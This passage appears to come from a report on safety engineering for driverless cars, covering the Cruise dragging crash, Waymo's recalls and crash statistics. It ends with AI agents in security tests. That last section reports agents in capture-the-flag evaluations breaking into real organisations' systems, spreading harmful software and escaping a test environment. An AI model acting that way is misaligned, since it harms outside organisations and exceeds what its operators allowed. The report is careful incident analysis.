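The estimate also treats all events as equally serious. If the rare hazards in the example are on average ten times as harmful as the common ones, fixing what appeared in 10 million miles removes half the events but only 10% of the expected harm. A hazard that occurs once in 10 billion miles and kills many people would add 0.0005% to the total hazard rate, too little to show up in the estimate. For such events, engineers need hazard analysis, which lets them consider severity without waiting for an accident.

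Finally, the claim that half of the hazard rate remains assumes that every fix works. Koopman suspects that correcting bad behaviour can be laborious in a car that learns to drive as a single neural network, because engineers must work out which training data will change that behaviour. If only half of the fixes worked in the long-tail example, about three-quarters of the original hazard rate would remain.

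### Can anyone measure an unknown set?

Engineers can estimate the combined rate of hazards that nobody has identified, but not how many kinds there are. Suppose the car in the example has a million rare hazards that each occur once per 100 billion miles, instead of 10,000 that each occur once per billion. In 10 million miles, the fleet would see about 100 of them once each, compared with 99 before, so engineers could not use the record to tell the two cases apart. In both cases, though, the formula correctly estimates that about half of the hazard rate remains after the fixes.

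The rate of unseen hazards is therefore easier to measure than their number, and it matters more to pedestrians. Good–Turing, which estimates this rate, works with any mixture of rare and common hazards, unlike the method that estimates the number by comparing two teams' hazard lists.

The critic's objection is stronger when conditions change. A record from dry streets in Arizona contains no information about driving on ice in Boston, and a fleet that has never operated through an earthquake has no data on how its cars would perform in one. The estimate applies only to more driving of the same sort, with the same software, in the same places. A company that enters a new city has to start a new count. Companies also can't use the estimate to decide what to fix, because the formula doesn't identify any of the missing scenarios.

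Koopman thinks that companies will probably not solve the long-tail problem through training in the foreseeable future. He argues that they only ever had to find enough unusual cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, not all of them, and he expects this to take at least another decade, if it is possible at all. Robotaxi companies currently rely on remote staff to help when a car's software cannot reliably identify something, such as the colour of a traffic light.

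This fallback works only if the car sends a request for help. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a car may keep driving when it should request help. The remote assistant also needs time to understand the scene, perhaps tens of seconds, and enough control over the car to resolve the problem.

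## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023

Remote staff can help a driverless car only if it waits for their response. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. The taxi, which had no passengers, requested help from its remote staff but drove on before they could respond, with the woman trapped underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with many passages in Exponent's redacted. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The timings come from the car's recordings and are probably reliable, but Exponent's opinions about what was avoidable warrant more caution.

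### The first impact

At 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the robotaxi's lane. During that time, the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived. Oncoming traffic then stopped her in the next lane, where the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking.

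The robotaxi's software was tracking both the pedestrian and the car that hit her, and almost two seconds before that collision, the paths it predicted for them met. But it checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other.

The Nissan carried the woman for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, where she landed 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have narrowly avoided her if it had braked at that moment. It sent its first braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

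Exponent's summary suggests that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with the firm's own calculation that the software had about two seconds after that collision to start braking. Exponent makes a better case that a human driver would probably have hit her too. A driver needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than one second to stop, and only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts.

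In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) argues that the robotaxi should have slowed earlier. California law requires drivers to reduce speed for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to react when the pedestrian came back into its lane.

### Why the car moved again

The robotaxi braked hard after the impact and stopped. It then caused further injury by moving off, for reasons that Exponent traced step by step:

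1. The software loses its steady track of the woman after the Nissan hits her. Just before the robotaxi reaches her, the lidar units used to locate a collision can detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane.
2. The car detects a collision. To work out where it happened, the software checks the last tracked positions of nearby objects, and wrongly concludes that she is at the side of the car.
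3. For a frontal collision, the software would have chosen an emergency stop. For a side collision, it chooses a milder response, which is to stop in the outermost lane.
4. The car comes to a halt 1.78 seconds after the impact. It is already in the outermost lane, but its map has the edge of that lane wrongly labelled, so the software does not accept the position.
5. One-twentieth of a second later, the car moves off to pull over. It reaches 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and drags the woman about 20 feet (6 metres).
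6. Her body resists the car's motion and a wheel spins. The software detects that the wheels are no longer turning together, treats this as a fault in the car, and stops.

Without the wheel fault, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block looking for a place to stop.

When the software chose a response to a collision, it treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so its failure to classify the woman did not affect that choice. But it got her position wrong. A camera on the left side showed her lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

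Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, so this was what ISO calls a performance insufficiency. It also concluded that an alert human driver would have felt the impact and not driven on without finding out what had happened. A person would very probably have done better than the robotaxi after the impact, though perhaps not before it.

### The minimal risk condition

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that its cars pulled over out of traffic after many kinds of collision, to reduce danger and disruption. A car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the road, and another vehicle may hit it. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis that blocked streets or got in their way. Koopman thinks this criticism may have influenced the design, but the only reason the published reports give is the aim of reaching a *minimal risk condition*.

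SAE J3016, the car industry's standard set of definitions for automated driving, uses this term for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible. California's regulations define it as a low-risk condition that a car enters when its driving system fails or a human driver does not take over on request.

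Neither definition fits the San Francisco crash. The driving system had not failed, and the main danger was to someone the car had already hit. By the first definition, the robotaxi had arguably reached a minimal risk condition when it first stopped, and it then moved again to reach a better one.

Cruise's plan for faults in the car had a similar gap. It ranked faults in five levels by how well the car could still drive. At the third level, the car would pull over to the side of the road. It would stop quickly in its lane only at the fifth level, after completely losing its main self-driving functions. The published descriptions of these levels do not mention people near or under the car.

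Engineers also design fallbacks around assumptions about the situation. Safe mode suits a spacecraft if there is nothing nearby to hit, and pulling over suits a car if nobody is underneath it. Because a fallback runs mainly in abnormal scenarios, it is likely to run when such assumptions are false. Designers therefore have to analyse the fallback for hazards as carefully as they analyse normal driving.

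In this crash, the car only had to stay where it was. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should locate all nearby pedestrians and cyclists, including any underneath it, and wait for remote staff to confirm before it moves. Cruise's staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to interview notes, one of them saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, so the staff would probably have kept the car still if it had waited.

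Waiting would have blocked a lane for longer, but a car that has just hit something it cannot identify risks much more by moving. Waiting is still the wrong response in some places, such as a railway crossing, and stopped cars can cause other problems, as Waymo's did during a power cut.

### Finding the hazard in advance

Some Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and chief executive Kyle Vogt reportedly called it an "edge case". Koopman replies that it is quite foreseeable that a collision could throw a pedestrian into another lane. He adds that the published material does not show whether Cruise had identified and accepted the risk or had never recorded it.

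The crash was partly a missed variant of a scenario Cruise had a response for, a frontal collision with a pedestrian. In this variant, the person was lying on the ground and mostly hidden from the sensors. The crash was also a combination, because the error in the map helped to set the car moving.

Analysts could have found the hazard without imagining the Nissan. In STPA, they would ask when a command to pull over would be dangerous, and one answer is when somebody is under the car. They would then ask why the software might give the command anyway. Possible reasons include that it lost track of the pedestrian or got the impact location wrong. A HAZOP team could apply the guide word "other than" to the impact location and consider what the car does if it classifies a frontal collision as a side collision.

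Both analyses start with what the fallback does, so it doesn't matter whether the person fell off a bicycle, fainted in the road or came to be there some other way.

### The permit and the recall

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet. In November it recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise reported that with the updated software the car would have remained stationary on 2 October.

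Cruise had searched its driving records and run simulations for three weeks to find out how often the problem could recur. It estimated one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only a little over 5 million miles in total, so they could easily have gone without such a crash until then.

New York's taxis, by comparison, had one crash with a death or serious injury per 134 million miles. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a collision that risks serious injury may not cause one. Still, a single weakness that led to such collisions at the rate Cruise estimated could make a robotaxi more dangerous than a New York taxi, even if nothing else went wrong.

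### General rules for unpredicted events

The recall corrected the response to one kind of collision. Marron and colleagues intend their broader rules for events that nobody listed, and several of their proposals apply to this crash:

| Proposal | Likely effect in this crash |
|---|---|
| When you sense danger, get away | Harmful, because pulling out of traffic is a version of this rule |
| When you cannot understand what is happening, slow down | Could have prevented the impact, if losing track of a nearby person counted as not understanding |
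| Use general knowledge of the world | Helpful, because a person who was a few feet away two seconds ago must still be close |
| Notice when an action does not have the intended result | Ended the dragging, but late |
| Ask for help | No use, because the car asked and did not wait |
| Let people nearby or in a control centre step in | Kept the car still for the rescue, but could not prevent the dragging |

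The rule about slowing down looks the most promising. The software first stopped tracking the woman about two seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 16 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped before reaching it by braking at only about 0.2 g.

People in a city disappear behind vans and buses all the time, so a car that braked whenever it lost sight of someone would be a hazard to the traffic behind it. Engineers would need a narrower trigger, such as a person disappearing just as another vehicle reaches her, and to write it they would have to think of something very close to this crash.

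The same rule would have helped less after the impact, because the software computed a definite but wrong location for the woman, and nothing indicated that the result was uncertain.

A safer trigger would be the contact itself. After hitting anything that might be a person, the car would stay still until a human allowed it to move. The trusted monitor that Sifakis and Harel described in 2022 could enforce this rule whether the main software had classified the impact as side or frontal. Cruise's car had the necessary information, since it had detected a collision and was treating the object as a possible pedestrian. Engineers would still have to list exceptions, such as the railway crossing.

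The wheel check is the best evidence for general rules. Cruise's engineers wrote it to detect faults in the car, and it stopped the dragging without any information about a trapped person. But it was slow. The wheel spun about two seconds after the car moved off, the software declared a fault two seconds later, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

Marron and colleagues also propose giving machines responsibilities as well as goals. In their example, a taxi that cannot finish a trip finds its passenger another way to travel. A robotaxi with a responsibility towards anyone it hits would call an ambulance. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called emergency services, and a bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

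These rules can conflict. After a collision, the car would have to leave the lane to follow "get away" but stay put to follow "slow down". Marron and colleagues suggest that designers rank a machine's possible states by desirability so that it can choose between them. Cruise's software in effect had such a ranking, which put stopping at the edge of the road above stopping in a traffic lane. That order is sensible after most minor collisions, so engineers who checked it only against those would have had no reason to change it.

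## Waymo's robotaxis, 2024 to 2026

Cruise lost its California permits after one crash. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has kept operating, so there is a much longer record of what it discovered after release. Its service grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to over 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Компанія Waymo відкрила підліткам доступ до роботаксі у шести містах США*, a Ukrainian report citing TechCrunch.

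When a company finds a safety defect in its vehicles, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update, and the cars can often stay on the road in the meantime. Waymo writes its own reports, and in six of them, from February 2024 to July 2026, it left the cause field blank or marked it "not reported", although its defect descriptions often explain a good deal.

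| Recall filed | Condition | Vehicles | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | A pickup towed at an angle | 444 | Software update, December 2023 to January 2024 |
| June 2024 | A utility pole in an alley | 672 | Software and map updates, May to June 2024 |
| May 2025 | Chains and gates across the road | 1,212 | Software update, November to December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update, November 2025 |
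| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | Temporary limits on where and in what weather the cars drive |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No driverless freeway trips until a remedy is ready |
| November 2026 | Police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update, September to November 2026 |

Each recall covered most or all of the driverless fleet, so the recall sizes also show how fast the fleet grew. A weakness that caused one incident a year among 444 cars would cause one about every five weeks among 4,488.

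### A towed truck, a pole and a chain

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's trailing wheels pointed to one side, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind, mispredicted the pickup's path and hit it at low relative speed. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo describes this towing arrangement as exceptionally rare, which is probably true. The second car also hit the pickup because it had the same software as the first and nothing kept it away.

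A human driver would have kept back from a truck moving so oddly, even without knowing why it moved that way. Waymo's software could handle towed vehicles, but the company had missed this variant. A HAZOP team could have found it by applying the guide word "other than" to the direction a towed vehicle faces.

The next recall followed a failure by combination. On 21 May 2024, a car without passengers was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide:

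- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the part where cars drive.
- The software gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object stood nearby that the car would have avoided.

Waymo changed both the software and the map, so that either could prevent a similar crash if the other was wrong.

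Waymo took much longer to fix collisions with chains and gates. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after reports of 22 incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* quotes the agency as saying that several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which hurt anyone. Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on updates when the investigation began, but the final update did not reach the whole fleet until 26 December 2024, two years after the first listed collision. Waymo claims only that the update made such collisions much less likely.

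### School buses and a software change

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus but then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo traced this to an older feature and a newer software change that worked badly together. The feature made a car move if it was holding up a priority vehicle, such as a bus. The change, in a release dated 20 August, altered how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car drove past.

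NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such cases, and updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but no car had hit anyone.

The old feature was harmless as long as the predictions were right, so a hazard analysis done before August would have been out of date by September. Engineers can guard against this by rerunning their old scenarios after every change. That would have caught this fault only if one of those scenarios had the car wait behind a bus long enough for the software to treat it as in the way.

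In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed, because most of the school bus violations under review happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The later violations could have a different cause, since a car can pass a school bus illegally for several reasons.

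### Dead traffic lights in San Francisco

One Saturday in December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco substation cut power to more than 137,000 customers and put out traffic lights. Waymo had foreseen dark signals and programmed its cars to treat such junctions as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Many cars froze instead, their fallback for situations the software could not interpret. This account comes from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, which reviewed hundreds of pages of public records.

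A car that stops in this way normally contacts remote staff, some of them in the Philippines, who can prompt it to continue. That day the staff received far more requests than they could answer. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven closed a road at Alamo Square. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to the burning substation lost several minutes moving another.

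City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone, while 911 calls rose by 40%. Mayor Daniel Lurie could not get through at first either. When he reached one of Waymo's chief executives, he demanded that the company stop its service in the city, and it did. A public hearing later established that robotaxis had stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day. Around 60 cars had to be moved by hand.

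Waymo's designers had a response for one car at a dark traffic signal and a fallback if that response failed, but no adequate plan for hundreds of cars needing the fallback at once. STPA could have revealed this gap, since overloaded remote staff were one of the causes in the dark junction example.

### When many cars ask for help at once

A small staff can assist a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose five assistants serve 1,000 cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer ten requests a minute. If each car needs help once every five hours, the fleet makes about 3.3 requests a minute, and cars seldom wait long.

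Now suppose a power cut makes every car ask for help after six minutes of driving. The staff still answer ten requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets help only once every 100 minutes on average. It drives for six of those minutes and stands in the road for the other 94. In general, if *N* cars share a staff that can answer *c* requests a minute, and each car drives for *d* minutes between requests, an overloaded system leaves each car stopped for about

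*N* ÷ *c* − *d* minutes at a time.

These figures are invented, but they show why adding a few staff would not help much. With ten assistants, each car would still be stopped for 44 minutes at a time. The company would need nearly 80 assistants to clear requests as fast as they came in.

Conditions can be worse than the formula implies, because a stopped car blocks the street for other robotaxis, which then need help too. A request can also take much longer than 30 seconds. According to GSMinfo, Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, puts the average time to resolve a robotaxi delay at about 20 minutes.

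Reducing the number of requests is easier than adding staff. Engineers can raise the cars' confidence at dark traffic signals so that they seldom request help. A company can also tell cars that are still moving to park as soon as the queue reaches a set length, without waiting for a mayor to call. Neither measure helps with a failure that stops the cars themselves. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. The trigger was a fault in the service in Wuhan and an outside event in San Francisco, but in both cities a single cause disabled many cars at once, which would not happen to a hundred human drivers outside a traffic jam.

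The San Francisco mayor's office now believes robotaxis work well in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones, and it uses virtual boundaries to keep them away from large events.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away.

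The car had recognised the danger, but its response was too weak. An STPA analyst would record this as a failure to command a stop when the road ahead is impassable. However, a car that stopped for all standing water would risk being hit from behind on fast roads. To decide when to stop, the software has to estimate the water's depth from its surface, which people also do badly.

On the same day, Waymo began using weather information and map changes to keep its cars away from such roads, and it filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles on 6 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls these limits an interim remedy. They narrow the operational design domain but don't improve how the car handles floods, so they work only where Waymo expects a flood. In May, the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California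 DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, had a similar problem with smoke and recalled over 100 vehicles in July 2026 after one drove into an active emergency. According to Engadget, the Zoox software had failed to identify the smoke, so its engineers had to improve detection, whereas Waymo's had to change what the car does after detecting the hazard.

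### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Within six months its cars were driving into construction zones, and they did so again after a recall.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has measures against this |
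| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Its cars begin to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more cars enter closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo changes its operating limits to keep cars away from closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
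| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

In May, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove through a construction zone. Slade told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the highway for a residential area. A human driver might have missed one sign in the dark, but would have had several more chances to notice the mistake.

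NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the entries of 18 May to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, a car avoiding something in its own lane could move into the next lane, which is empty because road workers have closed it.

To fix these problems, Waymo's engineers improved the car's recognition of construction zones and its response to emergency vehicles in them, gave the zones higher priority relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detects that it may already be inside one. Waymo also introduced better checks for planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. All the driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

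Waymo then kept expanding its service. It began freeway rides in Austin in September, and on 27 October, in the middle of the new series of entries, it was about to add almost 250 square miles to its service area in five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted after two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that on 6 November a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder to do so. Waymo's filing dates an incident involving three cars to 9 November,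 so either two groups of three entered closed lanes within a week or one of the dates is wrong.

The DMV called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present in the construction zones and Waymo's cars had kept entering them after the company took corrective action for similar incidents in May. The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo demonstrates that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo had no final remedy at the end of November.

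### Why a known problem came back

By May, everyone at Waymo who dealt with freeways knew that its robotaxis were entering construction zones. The robotaxis kept entering them for several reasons, some of which are inferred from the sequence of events.

Construction zones can take many forms. In April the cars missed signs at a closed ramp, and in May they drove between cones. In the autumn they failed to recognise lanes closed off with cones, patrol cars or work vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Road crews set out their equipment differently every night, so an engineer who fixes the arrangement that caused the last incident has dealt with only one of a great many variants. Engineers can vary a recorded scene in simulation, or have a generative model do it, but they still have to decide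 which differences matter.

This is harder when hazards conflict. Better recognition of cones does not settle how the car should choose between a closed lane and a stopped lorry. The school bus recall involved the same kind of conflict, between "do not hold up the bus" and "stay where you are". When engineers adjust a priority after one incident, they also change the outcome in many other situations, most of which they have not examined.

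Some of Waymo's measures also depend on information from outside the company. Waymo can route its cars around a planned closure if the road authority has announced it and the crew keeps to the plan, but not around a traffic break that the Highway Patrol started a minute earlier. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the 6 November change was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three days later three cars were in lanes marked with cones.

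The fleet had changed too. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, because only that system could use freeways without a driver. The autumn incidents involved both the fifth and sixth generations.

Even if no car entered a closed lane in the 98 days between 25 June and 1 October, that was weak evidence that the fix worked. By the same rule of three that applies to miles without a death, Waymo could be 95% confident only that entries happened less than about once every 33 days. Eight cars entered closed lanes in the next 37 days, which is too many for bad luck alone, so the software, the roads or the amount of freeway driving had probably changed as well. The entries also came in groups. Five cars made the same mistake on 19 April and seven on 18 May, just as two had hit the same towed pickup in 2023. Waymo might have prevented some of these entries if it had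 closed a stretch of freeway to the whole fleet as soon as one car went wrong there.

The rule of three also suggests that, to show the DMV with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes, Waymo would have to drive them past about 3,000 closures without a single entry. It would have to start again if it changed the relevant software. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist steers away from the cones early, engineers can't tell whether the car would have done so by itself unless they replay the moment in simulation.

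### Police hand signals

The second recall of 19 November concerned a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic. The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The software had recognised the command but stopped applying it while the officer was out of sight. Waymo has linked only this collision to the fault, Tiền Phong reports, and it finished updating the cars on 6 November.

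A person who loses sight of a police officer for two seconds still knows that the officer is there. Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions when it relabelled her, and Cruise's software lost track of the woman lying in front of the car. Uber, Cruise and Waymo have now each had a crash in which the software failed to keep track of something it had already detected. HAZOP deals well with this kind of fault. When analysts apply the guide word "no" to the car's view of the officer after the signal, instead of before it, they are led directly to ask how long the car should keep waiting.

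### Waymo's own account

Waymo presents its recalls as a sign that its safety process works. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson described the two in November as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as the company moves into more complex driving environments. In June, the company stressed that it had restricted freeway driving and told regulators voluntarily. It also points out that nobody was injured in the recent freeway incidents and no car hit anything.

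The evidence largely supports this account. ISO 21448 calls for companies to monitor their cars in use and correct the problems they find, and Waymo updated its software within days or weeks of most of these events. It fixed the towed-truck problem about two months before it filed a recall. But the account explains why a problem first appears better than why it returns. The construction-zone entries resumed after a recall meant to end them, and NHTSA suspects that the school bus violations did too.

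Waymo also argues that its cars prevent harm that people would cause. In January 2026, one of them struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. That would have removed about seven-eighths of its kinetic energy. Machines can be very good at reacting quickly to sudden events, and such events are much more common in cities than dead traffic lights.

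### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Most of the figures that compare Waymo with human drivers come from Waymo, though an independent one points in the same direction.

| Source | Measure | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2025 | Crashes reported to the police | 62% |
| Waymo, 2025 | Crashes that cause an injury | 78% |
| Waymo, 2025 | Crashes in which an airbag opens | 81% |
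| Waymo, 2026 | Crashes with a serious injury or worse | 92% to 95%, depending on the date |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Crashes in 2025 | About 65% |

The Insurance Institute's 65% reduction, reported by Engadget, is close to Waymo's own 62% for crashes reported to the police. Waymo's higher figures of 92% to 95% measure something different, and its data show a larger reduction for severe crashes than for minor ones. The independent result therefore supports Waymo's claim about crashes in general, but does not confirm its claim about serious injuries, which are much rarer.

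The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* includes its own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because the company put many more cars on the road. Residents notice that increase, but the rate is a better measure of a passenger's risk on one trip. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers when they were introduced in Austin, so Waymo's results don't show how safe driverless cars are in general.

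A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still handle abnormal scenarios worse. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance, 95 in routine traffic and five in abnormal scenarios. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet has 90% fewer crashes in routine traffic, because it has no drunk, texting or sleeping drivers, but three times as many in abnormal scenarios. The fleet has 9.5 + 15 = 24.5 crashes, about 75% fewer than the human drivers.

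The fleet's advantage depends on how common abnormal scenarios are. If the fleet moves to roads where they are three times as common, the human drivers have 95 + 15 = 110 crashes and the fleet has 9.5 + 45 = 54.5. The reduction falls from 75% to about 50%, although neither the cars nor the people drive any worse. Nobody has published the actual split between routine and abnormal crashes, so the example shows only that the two kinds of evidence are compatible.

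A crash comparison would leave out many of the events in Waymo's record. The 12 school bus citations, the 11 closed-lane entries in the autumn and the ambulance's 40-minute wait did not involve a collision, and none has been reported for the 1,600 long stops in San Francisco. Crash statistics are also a poor guide to what might have happened if a worker had been standing in one of the closed lanes.

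The safety figures also lag behind the service's expansion. Waymo's public freeway rides in California began only in November 2025, so the Insurance Institute's figure for that year comes almost entirely from other roads. It cannot show whether the cars are safer than human drivers at freeway speed, where a wrong turn through a row of cones could kill someone.

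## Software agents built on language models

A robotaxi in trouble has only a few options, such as braking, steering, stopping or calling for help, while a *software agent* has many more. A software agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a program that runs commands on a computer. The model receives a goal and a description of the tools as text, and writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request. This cycle can repeat thousands of times without anyone having to plan the steps in advance.

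Many abnormal scenarios for an agent would be familiar to an office worker. Someone asks it to update a report from a file that no longer exists. Someone asks it to empty an old folder that contains a note against deleting anything. Or someone asks it to wipe a test database but gives it the address of the live one that customers use. The agent can tell that something is wrong in the first two cases, but in the third it can follow its instructions exactly and destroy real data.

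### Security tests on real targets

Something like the third case happened repeatedly in 2026. Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it could carry out a cyberattack. In a common exercise called *capture the flag*, the agent must break into a computer on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Several companies use exercises built by the testing firm Irregular.

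In July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Claude's prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. In one incident, the made-up target had the same name as a real website, and Claude attacked the real one. In another, Claude published harmful software in a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it. In the third, Claude could not reach its intended target and broke into an unrelated company's system instead.

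In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during one of Irregular's exercises. The fictional target again shared its name with a real company, and the internet connection was open by mistake (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). OpenAI described a similar case in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, and The Record reports that Meta also confirmed an incident involving Irregular.

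Irregular argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its customers' disclosures all refer to one underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". Woodward, a critic, told The Record that a shared cause does not make them a single incident. Either way, the shared cause is concerning because one faulty setup exposed several companies' models to the same hazard, much as one power cut stopped many Waymo cars.

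### The assumption that failed

The exercises were safe only if everything the agent could reach was part of the simulation. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access. Irregular says realistic tests sometimes need a controlled connection, because real attackers use the internet. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on the testing procedures and safeguards.

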